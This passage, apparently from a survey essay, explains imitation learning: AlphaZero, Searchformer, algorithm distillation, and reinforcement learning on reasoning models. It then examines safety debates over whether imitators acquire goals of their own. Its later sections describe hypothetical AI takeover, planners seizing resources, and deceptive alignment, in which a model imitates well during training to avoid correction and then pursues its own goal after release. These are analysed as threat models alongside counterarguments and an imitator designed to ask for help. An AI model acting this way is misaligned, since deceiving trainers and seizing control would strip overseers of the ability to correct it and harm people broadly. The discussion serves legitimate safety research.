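To complete the round, Anthony and colleagues gave the search a bonus for moves to which the apprentice assigned high probability. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original one, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. The guided search became the new expert, and in a longer run of the loop, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts.

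The apprentice's training doesn't use the result of the game. The search selects moves by outcome, giving more simulations to those that win more simulated games, and the apprentice copies the moves it favours. The loop differs from ordinary cloning because the demonstrator keeps improving. Anthony and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator stayed the same, one version of their method would be DAgger.

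*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, in which a system repeatedly improves its policy and then learns the improved version. Because a tree search looks many moves ahead, each round can improve the policy more than choosing moves from one-move predictions would.

### Where AlphaZero uses outcomes

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starts from random play and uses no human games. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, one network gives both a probability $p_a$ for each move and a forecast $v$ of the result. A tree search with 800 simulations per move uses both outputs. After each game, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

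$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of the simulations that went to move $a$, and $z$ is the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to three moves, and the search runs 200, 560 and 40 simulations on them. The targets are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The middle term of the loss is 1.80 before training and falls towards 0.75 as the network's probabilities approach the targets.

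If the player goes on to lose, the second move's target remains 0.70. The defeat affects training only through the first term, which lowers the forecast for positions like this one. Lower forecasts then lead later searches away from such positions, and those searches supply new targets. A single defeat therefore never directly lowers a move's target, whereas an engineer who deletes failed runs removes every action in them, good or bad. Outcomes also affect the search itself, because the program uses the game's rules to score any simulated game that reaches its end.

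In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a newly trained player replaced the best one so far only after beating it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero omits this step and updates one network continually.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because the network directed the search to promising moves.

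AlphaZero with its search is a consequentialist agent in the strict sense. Without the search, its network imitates a planner. Jenner and colleagues investigated whether such a network itself plans by studying Leela, which learned through a similar loop. If the rules changed, a search that used the new rules would account for them immediately, while the network, like the tablebase, would reflect the old rules until someone rebuilt it.

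The method needs exact rules for simulating the results of actions, and a clear score at the end. A courier could use it with an accurate floor plan, but not in a building where nobody can predict what the trolleys and people will do. The trained network's skill also doesn't transfer to other tasks. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned all three games, but a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

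### Imitating a written search

AlphaZero's network learns only the results of its search. In 2024 two groups trained networks on written records of searches, including the dead ends. If the courier's operators had thought aloud, a similar record might read "A is locked, so try B; the corridor to B is blocked, so go back and take the stairs".

Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained a transformer to predict written records of searches by A*, a standard route-finding program. A* keeps a list of places it could explore next and takes the one with the lowest total of steps so far and estimated steps remaining. Each record listed every addition to and removal from that list on its own line, followed by the final plan. The transformer needed far fewer training examples than networks that learned only the plans.

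In a second stage, they had the network solve each puzzle several times, then trained it on the short searches that ended in an optimal plan. The resulting network, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles, with searches up to 26.8% shorter than those of the A* program it had first imitated. The network learned to search by imitation, but it became more efficient than A* because its later training data was selected by outcome.

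*Stream of Search* (2024), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 43, a record might try $3\times5=15$ and $15+8=23$, go back, and then find $5\times8=40$ and $40+3=43$. Simple search programs generated the records, many of which ended without a solution. A network trained on these records solved about 51% of new problems, compared with about 26% for a network trained only on correct, direct solutions.

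The researchers then trained the first network further on its own results, after which it solved 36% of the problems the search programs had left unsolved, including a few that none of those programs could solve.

Before that second stage, the Countdown network had learned only by behavioural cloning, yet it wrote down candidate steps, worked out their results, compared them with a stated target and abandoned those that failed. This is planning at run time in the strict sense, although it happens in text rather than within a single pass through the network. So pure imitation can produce planning if the recordings contain the planning, but most human recordings don't contain it. An operator's steering doesn't show the routes she rejected, and a published proof usually omits the failed attempts.

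Written search records don't guarantee success. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs had trouble with larger graphs even when they wrote out their search. Countdown and Sokoban also have exact rules, so a program can generate as many complete records as the researchers want.

### Imitating a learner

Unlike a search record, which covers a single decision, a learning history covers thousands, over which an initially incompetent learner gradually improves. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to imitate such histories.

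They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning program on many tasks and saved everything it observed, did and earned from its first attempts onwards. The transformer then learned to predict each action $a_t$ from the present observation $o_t$ and the history $h_{t-1}$ before it, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log P_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t)$$

This is the usual behavioural cloning loss, except that the input now includes earlier attempts and their rewards. Training does not maximise these rewards.

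The researchers then froze the network's parameters and gave it new tasks. As its own actions and rewards filled the history, its performance rose from one attempt to the next. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* reports that it improved faster than the program it had imitated. Networks trained only on recordings of already skilled agents didn't improve in the same way.

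The transformer may not have learned a general method of learning. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. In the Dark Room experiment, an agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid in which one hidden square gives a reward. Each position of that square counts as a separate task, which makes 81 nearly identical tasks. The hidden square also stays in the same place between attempts. A network could therefore succeed with the rule "if an earlier attempt ended in a reward, go where it ended; otherwise, wander".

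This rule also explains why recordings of skilled behaviour didn't help. Every attempt in them ended in a reward, so the network never saw what a learner does after a failure. The essay does not prove that the transformer used the rule, but the rule is enough to account for the result. It would have been more convincing to train a network only on hidden squares and then test it on a task with keys and boxes.

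Later work trained networks on more varied tasks. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, scrambled the observations and actions of one task in many ways so that a network could not rely on memorising one solution, and reported some success on different control tasks. A later project trained an agent on many randomly generated worlds and reported that it adapted to unfamiliar tasks, though it did not outperform good conventional learners on them.

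Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any of this demonstrates learning to learn. A person who watches a friend spend an hour discovering how to beat a video game may then beat it in five minutes, but she has copied the solution rather than the process of discovering it. As a test, Byrnes proposes stopping the recordings well before the original learner reaches its best performance. If the imitator has learned how to learn, it should improve beyond the best play in its recordings, as the original learner would have done. Another LessWrong user cited a graph from Kirsch and colleagues' work as an example of such improvement. Byrnes replied that the recordings probably included much better play than the graph showed, and the user conceded the point.

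Another user reported that a network trained on runs of 50 pulls to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines kept learning correctly up to 100 pulls. That rule needs only a count and an average for each machine. Learning to play a video game from camera images requires changing thousands or millions of numbers, so the result is weak evidence about harder learning problems.

### Two sources of competent action

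Byrnes argued more generally in February 2026 that an AI that invents a new technology must choose actions far better than random ones, and that in practice it can find them only through imitation of people who already know what to do or through consequentialism. By consequentialism he means methods that find actions because of their results, chiefly reinforcement learning and planning. He counts natural selection as a very slow method of this kind.

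When a reader asked how he could know there were no other methods, Byrnes answered that researchers had looked for decades and that any third method was beyond present understanding. That is a reasonable argument from experience, though it can't rule out a new method. Another reader objected that people also learn from surprising observations, with no demonstrator or reward. Byrnes replied that this improves their predictions but doesn't determine what they should do.

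The two sources often work together. AlphaZero's network imitates a search whose skill comes from outcomes, and a base model imitates people who learned partly by trial and error. Byrnes's distinction is therefore about where competence originally comes from, and a system can inherit skills produced by consequentialist learning without doing any such learning itself. His claim is strongest when there are no more demonstrations to imitate. He observes that humanity built language, science and industry without demonstrations from anyone more advanced, and expects that an AI system left alone for a century could do something comparable only if outcomes guided its learning.

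### Can a model learn open-ended learning by imitation?

Byrnes also argues that an imitator can't acquire that ability by copying people who have it. He imagines a network that watches a reinforcement learner practise the video game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of training. Engineers then freeze the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Byrnes expects the network to play about as well as the best it saw, but not to keep improving as the reinforcement learner would.

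Byrnes's reason is that the original improves by changing its weights millions of times, with each change building on earlier ones, and the frozen imitator would have to reproduce this in its activations. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer can imitate a few steps of such learning within a forward pass, and Byrnes accepts that result. He also accepts that an ideal imitator on an imaginary computer could reproduce the whole process. Ortega's idealised agent, which weighs essentially every program, is an imitator of that sort. Byrnes's claim is about networks that people can build and train.

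Byrnes's main example is a hypothetical language model whose training text excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. Developers then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, the text it can read while it works, and ask it to solve hard problems and extend the theory. He predicts that it will fail. To understand eigenvectors, a student must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. The student spends weeks on each idea until it is familiar enough to build on, but the model must make sense of the whole chain in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and it starts again with the same weights for the next word.

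Nobody has run this experiment, and the disagreement is about what the model could do to get round the limit.

One reply is that the model can write notes. For example, once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write a clear explanation for later passes to start from. Byrnes answers that the notes are just another textbook. He argues that the student's notebook wouldn't turn her earlier self into a mathematician, because her understanding came from changes in her brain. His opponent responds that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, to try several and to notice when one fails. *Prosaic Continual Learning* outlines such a training scheme, untested at the time of writing. It would score a model on later tasks, both similar and dissimilar, that it attempts with its own notes, and would penalise long notes.

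A second reply is that the model might store what it learns in its internal memory of the context. A transformer keeps some of the activations it computed for earlier words and can use them when processing later ones. If it reads a good explanation of matrices, the activations at the end might hold the new concept in a compact form, much as changed weights would. Byrnes objects that information in a transformer can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. The early layers of each pass can use only what had been computed for earlier words by the same depth. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the words the model writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces, each one conveys at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 of them convey fewer than 170,000 bits, while a large model's weights hold billions of numbers.

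This comparison favours Byrnes if a new field requires changes throughout the weights. But a good textbook is also only a few million bits long, and it is enough for a reader with the right background. The dispute depends on how much of linear algebra the model could assemble from concepts it already has, such as grids of numbers, functions and directions in space. One participant said that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because the training text already contains most of the necessary concepts.

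The remaining replies would let the weights change during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model did this at the time of writing, but describes research in that direction. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses training to produce the learning procedure itself, aiming for one that acquires new tasks without forgetting old ones. Another route is reinforcement learning on tasks that reward a model for learning as it goes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers this possible but expensive, and points out that developers lack open-ended tasks with rewards that a model can't exploit.

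Byrnes regards weight changes during use as consistent with his claim, because code written to update the weights would then do the learning. One critic proposed a mixed system, in which imitation determines how the weights should change and the system then changes them during use. Byrnes agreed in principle that imitation could pick out the right learning procedure from a family that engineers had already written. This narrows his claim considerably, to the view that a network with frozen weights cannot learn to do the equivalent of years of study. Another reader observed that this obstacle comes from the transformer's structure rather than from imitation. Byrnes himself believes that a frozen transformer trained by reinforcement learning would face it too.

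Researchers could test the claim by training a small model on text that excludes a self-contained branch of mathematics. The achievements of current large models can't settle it, because their training includes reinforcement learning and most of the concepts they use were in their training text.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

AlphaGo, which preceded AlphaZero, established the practice of first imitating people and then reinforcing success. Its developers trained a network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from human games. They then had the network play against versions of itself, adjusting it to make the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely.

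Without search, the reinforced network won over 80% of its games against the purely imitative one. But AlphaGo's search worked better when the imitative network suggested moves. The developers thought this was because people choose from a more varied set of promising moves, which helps a search that can examine many suggestions.

Anthony and colleagues compared this type of reinforcement learning with expert iteration in Hex. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained network, and expert iteration produced stronger play faster and more steadily. They attributed the stability to the search, which considers many possible replies and so is less likely to choose moves that work only against the current opponent.

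Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long solutions before they answer. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct or a generated program passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its success rate on a set of difficult competition problems, with one attempt each, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

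To find out, they compare success rates at one attempt and at many. As in best-of-$n$ sampling with a perfect judge, a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two types of problem. The base model succeeds in 10% of attempts at the first type and 2% at the second. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeds in 90% and 0%.

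| Model | Average success, one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better when given one attempt, but it no longer solves some problems that the base model sometimes could. This can happen because the probabilities of all possible solutions must add up to 1. When training makes an approach that often works more likely, rarer approaches become less likely, including those needed for the problems it no longer solves.

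Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one mathematics test with a large model, the base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve. On this evidence, new abilities came from imitation, and reinforcement learning mainly selected among abilities the model already had.

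Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment with strings of bits is a clear small-scale example of such selection. Two further studies from 2025 support the same view without using reinforcement learning. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du sampled from base models using a method that favours answers with a high overall probability under the model. On several tests, this nearly matched the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues steered a base model's activations at selected points in its text and closed up to 91% of the performance gap between it and a reasoning model. They concluded that base models can already reason and that later training teaches them when to do it.

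Critics question this measure because, on problems whose answer is a small number, a model may guess correctly after a flawed argument, and 1,000 attempts give it many chances to do so. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this standard, the reinforced model stayed ahead of the base model even at large numbers of attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid solutions from the base models, so guessing doesn't explain their whole result. Programming problems with thorough tests are also hard to pass by luck.

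Other critics argue that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was allowed. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, training produced little gain or even a loss when the models were allowed many attempts. This fits with Yue and colleagues' finding, because they tested mainly in areas that base models know well.

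Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a cleaner test from invented operations on strings of letters, so the combinations couldn't have appeared in the model's training text. The model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled it to handle longer combinations, while supervised training on correct solutions to the same problems did not.

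Both sides can be partly right. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would almost never find a success to strengthen. If training on easier problems first raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the model solves the five-step problem 59% of the time. Whether a model "has" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. If we allow unlimited attempts, the base model could be said to have had the ability all along, but so could a program that types at random, because both give the solution a positive probability. For most practical purposes, a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 attempts is absent.

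In 2026, Byrnes cited Yue, Karan, Venhoff and their colleagues to support his view that language models get their capabilities almost entirely from imitation. A commenter replied that developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, so conclusions from earlier models may not hold for newer ones. Outsiders can't easily check this for the strongest systems, because they would need to compare each one with its base model, which companies seldom release. The published experiments use smaller, open models and mostly short problems. The calculation above suggests that reinforcement learning could matter more for an agent that works for hours, because it has many more steps to get right.

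## Would an imitator of humans acquire goals of its own?

Suppose a company trains a network to imitate the emails of its sales staff. The network will write emails that pitch software, because the staff did. To write them well, it may also contain a planner that predicts how a customer will respond. It is a much stronger claim that this planner steers the whole network towards a goal that none of the staff pursued, such as getting customers to buy the network more computers.

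Few people doubt that imitators show human goals, and the Countdown network learned to plan, at least in writing, from imitation alone. The dispute is about the stronger claim that an imitator would acquire goals of its own.

### A planner without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued briefly that an imitator could acquire goals of its own. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible network biased towards simple explanations should learn something close to human planning when it learns to predict those decisions. But it probably won't recover the process exactly, so it may plan for ends that differ from ours, and may seek control or resources as a means to them. In Krueger's example, a human plans only so far ahead, or has a utility function with an upper limit, and an AI infers the same planning without the limit.

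Suppose the courier's operators could wedge open a heavy fire door. Finding a wedge takes ten minutes, but the open door saves one minute on every later delivery. An operator with eight deliveries left in her shift would lose two minutes overall, so she leaves the door alone. A planner that counts every future delivery wedges it open, and may then clear other people out of the corridors. The operator and the planner would still make the same ordinary choice between doors A and B.

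Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitating a human may be harmless, and that engineers could choose networks that are unlikely to plan. But he added that the human may know things the learner doesn't, in which case the learner's solution may look very different from hers.

Later that year, he discussed the argument online with Michael Cohen, who had proposed imitating humans as a route to safe AI. Krueger said he was mainly worried about better-than-human planning, which he thought was probably simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen replied that the data would soon rule it out, because a powerful planner would take over the world for the sake of almost any goal, and the people in the recordings don't do that.

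This reply works only if the recordings contain enough choices on which the two planners would differ. Suppose the unlimited planner is 20 bits simpler, so that the learner initially favours it by about a million to one. Suppose also that whenever the planners would act differently, the human-like one gives the operator's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited one gives it 0.1. Each such choice shifts the odds towards the human-like planner by a factor of nine, so seven are enough to reverse the initial advantage. But if no operator ever had the chance to wedge the door open, and the planners agree everywhere else, the recordings can't distinguish them and the learner still favours the simpler one.

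Cohen and Hutter discuss Krueger's argument under the name "simplicity of optimality". In their version, "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". At some point, the simpler idea will be the imitator's best description of some human actions. The imitator will then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which typically starts with taking control of humanity.

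They answer that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a theory in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few would be cumbersome. They add that no human has ever acted optimally in this extreme sense. Even an author who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from one who first takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

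This seems right for large collections of recorded human behaviour, which include many people who stop when the work is good enough, go home at five and leave resources unused. An unlimited planner predicts such people badly. The recordings provide less evidence about limits that people stay within only because they have no choice.

Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. He pictured a neural network's training as a series of sudden insights, with corrections in between. The network might learn to plan before it learned how limited human planning is, and it would be dangerous in the meantime. Another participant thought further training might not fix this. Once the network contains a rough agent, training can reduce the network's errors either by making the agent more human or by making it better at working out what humans would do. He thought the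 second was more likely.

During ordinary behavioural cloning, the training program compares the network's predictions with the recordings but does not act on the predictions. A half-trained planner could therefore do harm only if developers released it too early or if it somehow survived the rest of training.

### What people would do with more power

Cohen and Hutter's main argument, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, is that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be a very poor imitation of a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, so anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a careful argument for every step. Cohen and Hutter's reasoning doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

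In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader objected that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the ability to get and spend it. He still thought that imitation was probably safe, but only because he didn't expect it to produce systems with godlike powers.

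A defender of the paper replied that most people soon reach a point where extra wealth isn't worth much risk, and that extinction would kill a person's own family and friends. Another reader pointed out that some people, including some terrorists, do want mass death, and that someone could train an imitator on them. The defender answered that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models.

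The objection about ability weakens the premise about control more than the premise about extinction, and it is more serious for a system that runs in many copies. An imitator with ordinary human motives and skills may be about as dangerous as one person, but a company could run thousands of copies day and night, each working faster than a human. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen asked whether fast imitations of people could together prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that seven billion of them could take over the world, and thought it plausible that a thousand could. He expected their operators to keep them in check with rewards and punishments, but another participant doubted that people had ever found a very robust way to maintain power over so many.

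An imitator that misused such power would be pursuing human goals with greater means than humans have, so this danger exists even if the imitator never acquires a goal of its own.

### When the predictor contains a planner

Cohen and Hutter attribute what they call the "rational subroutine" argument to Yudkowsky. According to this argument, an imitator that can simulate people who reason from ends to means contains the ability to reason this way itself. The part of the imitator that does this reasoning will probably discover that gaining control over humans best serves its ends, and so it will take control. In the 2023 remark they cite, Yudkowsky claims only that such an imitator has the ability.

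They reply that a planner needs to be given a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. To predict a factory manager's emails, the imitator might give its planner the goal of producing computers, with the manager's keystrokes as the available actions. The planner would then return a list of keystrokes, but no computers get built unless something sends the emails. To pursue a goal through the imitator's own hardware, a planner would need different inputs, with the contents of the computer's memory as its available actions. Predicting a manager doesn't require those inputs. It doesn't require tireless optimisation either, because managers plan fairly lazily.

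This correctly distinguishes having a planner from being directed by one, but it doesn't show that the plans stay harmless, because the imitator outputs the email it predicts. If the company connects the imitator to a mail server, the plan goes ahead and serves the manager's goal as the imitator represents it.

In the "attention director" argument, the internal planner instead chooses what to compute. A good predictor has to make such choices, for example whether to focus on the manager's budget or on her mood, and it makes them with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources, so according to the argument, the planner will recognise this and seek control.

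Cohen and Hutter trace this argument to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which is about a superintelligence that only answers questions, not about imitators. Yudkowsky argued that such a system needs goals to decide how to think, and that the optimisation involved must be very powerful and could have unforeseen effects. One failure he mentioned was a universe filled with tiny users who ask easy questions. The step-by-step route from attention to control is largely a reconstruction.

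The reply starts from the fact that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. More importantly, the part that directs attention needs some model of what its choices lead to. In a simple model, a choice affects only the rest of the computation, and nothing matters after the prediction is finished. In a more complicated model, the choice also affects a computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. Both models fit past experience, because engineers build computers so that how a calculation proceeds has no visible effect outside until the output appears. A learner that favours simple explanations should therefore learn the simple model.

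One could object that a predictor of humans already knows much about Earth, including the computers on it, so the complicated model requires nothing extra. Cohen and Hutter answer that to choose between options, the planner also needs to know what would happen under each of them, including those it never takes. No description of the actual world contains the rules that connect these options to outside events, so the planner would have to add them.

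The argument is strongest for a network trained on fixed recordings. If an agent acts, observes the results and then trains on its own history, its training data includes cases where its outputs changed the world, so the simple model no longer fits the data. Training on many descriptions of how AI systems work might also make the extra rules easier for a network to represent than the argument assumes.

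In another online debate, a participant distinguished systems that optimise because they imitate people who do from systems that optimise in order to imitate better. He thought the language models of the time were mostly of the former kind, because it is much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person who solves it than by giving them a text they can predict only by solving the problem. Another participant expected this to change as networks grow. A human brain is very complicated, so a learner might find it simpler to represent an agent that works out how people behave from general knowledge. A third answered that such an agent would take a lot of computation to run, which might outweigh the advantage of its simplicity. The second participant couldn't name a milestone at which the change should appear.

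### Good behaviour as a way to survive training

Hubinger and colleagues described how a planner with foreign goals could survive to the end of training, and called this deceptive alignment. In an imitator, the network would contain an agent with a goal of its own, which knows that it runs on a computer on Earth and that training changes the network whenever it predicts poorly. To keep its goal from being changed, the agent would make the network imitate humans well throughout training, then act on the goal after release. This network can be as accurate on the training data as one that simply imitates.

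Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples were about reinforcement learning, so the argument needs separate support for imitators. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, not that it was likely.

One of their objections is that training keeps parts of a network because they help with the present prediction, and an agent can help with that without modelling a world that continues after the next weight update or knowing which future network counts as "itself". A planner only needs to know the effects of its available actions.

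They also doubt that the agent could protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to compute what a human would do, and during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the result, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the agent with a fixed "yes", or reuse its part of the network for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions. Since the agent can only approve or not approve, it has little influence over how training changes its weights.

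The prediction loss alone doesn't guarantee that training will remove the agent. If the agent always approves, removing it changes no predictions and so leaves the loss the same. The pressure to remove it must come from a preference for simpler networks, or from the accuracy gained by replacing it with something more useful. Cohen and Hutter rely on both and admit that their argument is not conclusive. The argument becomes more complicated if the same weights both run the agent and predict the human, although they expect the agent to degrade then too, as an unused skill does when a network keeps training on another.

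They also respond to two other arguments. Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data so that they can slip in harmful "mistakes" later. They reply that a hypothesis that explains the same data without the beings is simpler. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that takes itself for a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts out the ending. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a plan that works.

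### Rare situations

Most of these replies assume the imitator is accurate. But an imitator with a low average loss can still be wrong in rare situations, such as a fire alarm.

An imitator of humans will also face situations that no human has been in. It might work at a hundred times human speed, manage copies of itself or see clear evidence that it is a computer program. When another participant raised such cases in 2019, Cohen suggested asking whether the real humans would try to take over the world if someone called them in to choose the next action. If they wouldn't, an accurate imitation wouldn't either. This doesn't resolve the worry that a network might predict the humans' actions incorrectly.

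Inaccuracy doesn't by itself give an imitator goals of its own. A network that has never seen a situation may do something pointless, or repeat a habit, as the cloned courier does at a locked door. Such errors can be very harmful, but unlike the errors of a planner with its own goal, they don't all push in the same direction. Sparse examples are therefore consistent with the stronger claim but give no evidence for it.

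### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator for environments that never restart. When it is unsure what to do, it asks the demonstrator. Earlier guarantees assumed that a learner could start over, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator and an initial weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it raises the weights of the policies that predicted her action well. It takes a policy seriously if the policy's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. Let $\Pi^\alpha$ be the set of these policies. After the history $h$, the imitator takes action $a$ itself with probability

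$$\pi^i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a\mid h)$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose the courier takes two policies equally seriously, and A is locked for the first time.

| Candidate policy | Go to A | Go to B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the usual door | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Take the nearest open door | 0.05 | 0.95 |
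| Lowest value | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When A is locked, the courier goes to A 5% of the time, goes to B 5% of the time, and asks the operator the other 90%. When A is open, it never needs to ask, because both policies give A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05. Each time A is locked and the operator chooses B, the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards the nearest-open-door policy. With $\alpha=0.001$, three such answers are enough for the courier to drop the other policy.

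If the demonstrator's true policy is on the list with initial weight $w$, the probability that it always stays in the set is at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, that is 99%. While the true policy is in the set, the imitator can't choose an action by itself with higher probability than the demonstrator would, because the minimum includes her own probability. Including the times when the imitator asks her and she chooses the action, the action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times hers, so an action she would never take has probability zero.

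This also restricts a planner with goals that differ from the operator's. Suppose one candidate policy imitates the operator perfectly until a certain day and then tries to seize the building. On that day its action differs from the true policy's, so the courier gives the attempt a probability of zero and asks for help.

Asking all the time would make the imitator safe but useless. Cohen and colleagues proved that it asks less and less often:

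$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The requests may never stop, but they have to become rarer for the sum to stay finite.

Their main theorem concerns bad events over a whole run. Let $p$ be the probability that some event happens within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let $s$ be the right-hand side of the limit on requests. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays in the set, is at most

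$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

For a run of fixed length, this bound goes to zero as $p$ does, so events that are rare enough under the demonstrator are also rare under the imitator. The bound applies to events of any severity, whereas earlier results assumed a limit on how bad a mistake could be.

But the bound falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. With two actions, $w=0.01$, $\alpha=0.0001$ and a single step, $p$ has to be below about $10^{-73{,}000}$ before the bound drops below 1 and becomes informative. The direct argument gives a much tighter bound for short runs. Since $1+\theta$ is at most 2, the event's probability is at most $2p$ after one step and $1{,}024p$ after ten.

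In a small simulation, the imitator also did far better than the theorems guarantee. It replaced a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it started with 531,441 candidate policies for the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. For these settings, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $10^{50}$.

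Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the true policy must be on the list and that $\alpha$ must be chosen well. No list of computer programs is likely to contain an exact description of a real person, and engineers have to set $\alpha$ well below the true policy's initial weight without knowing that weight. The theorem about bad events also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the human took it. Someone must always be available to answer in time, which is realistic for restaurant bookings but not for a car about to crash. The theorem compares the imitator with the demonstrator, so it doesn't protect against harm that she would probably cause herself.

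Behavioural cloning normally trains a single network, so there are no rival policies to compare. In some earlier experiments, researchers trained several networks and asked a human when the networks' outputs differed too much. Cohen and colleagues report that this made the imitator more robust. Several networks are only a rough substitute for rival policies, though, because networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

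### Imitators as a restraint on reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learners or other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They think regulators should restrict these systems and treat imitators more lightly. The lighter treatment wouldn't cover most current language-model agents, which start as imitators and then go through reinforcement learning. It may also not cover future systems that keep learning as they work, which Byrnes expects to need some further process that changes their weights.

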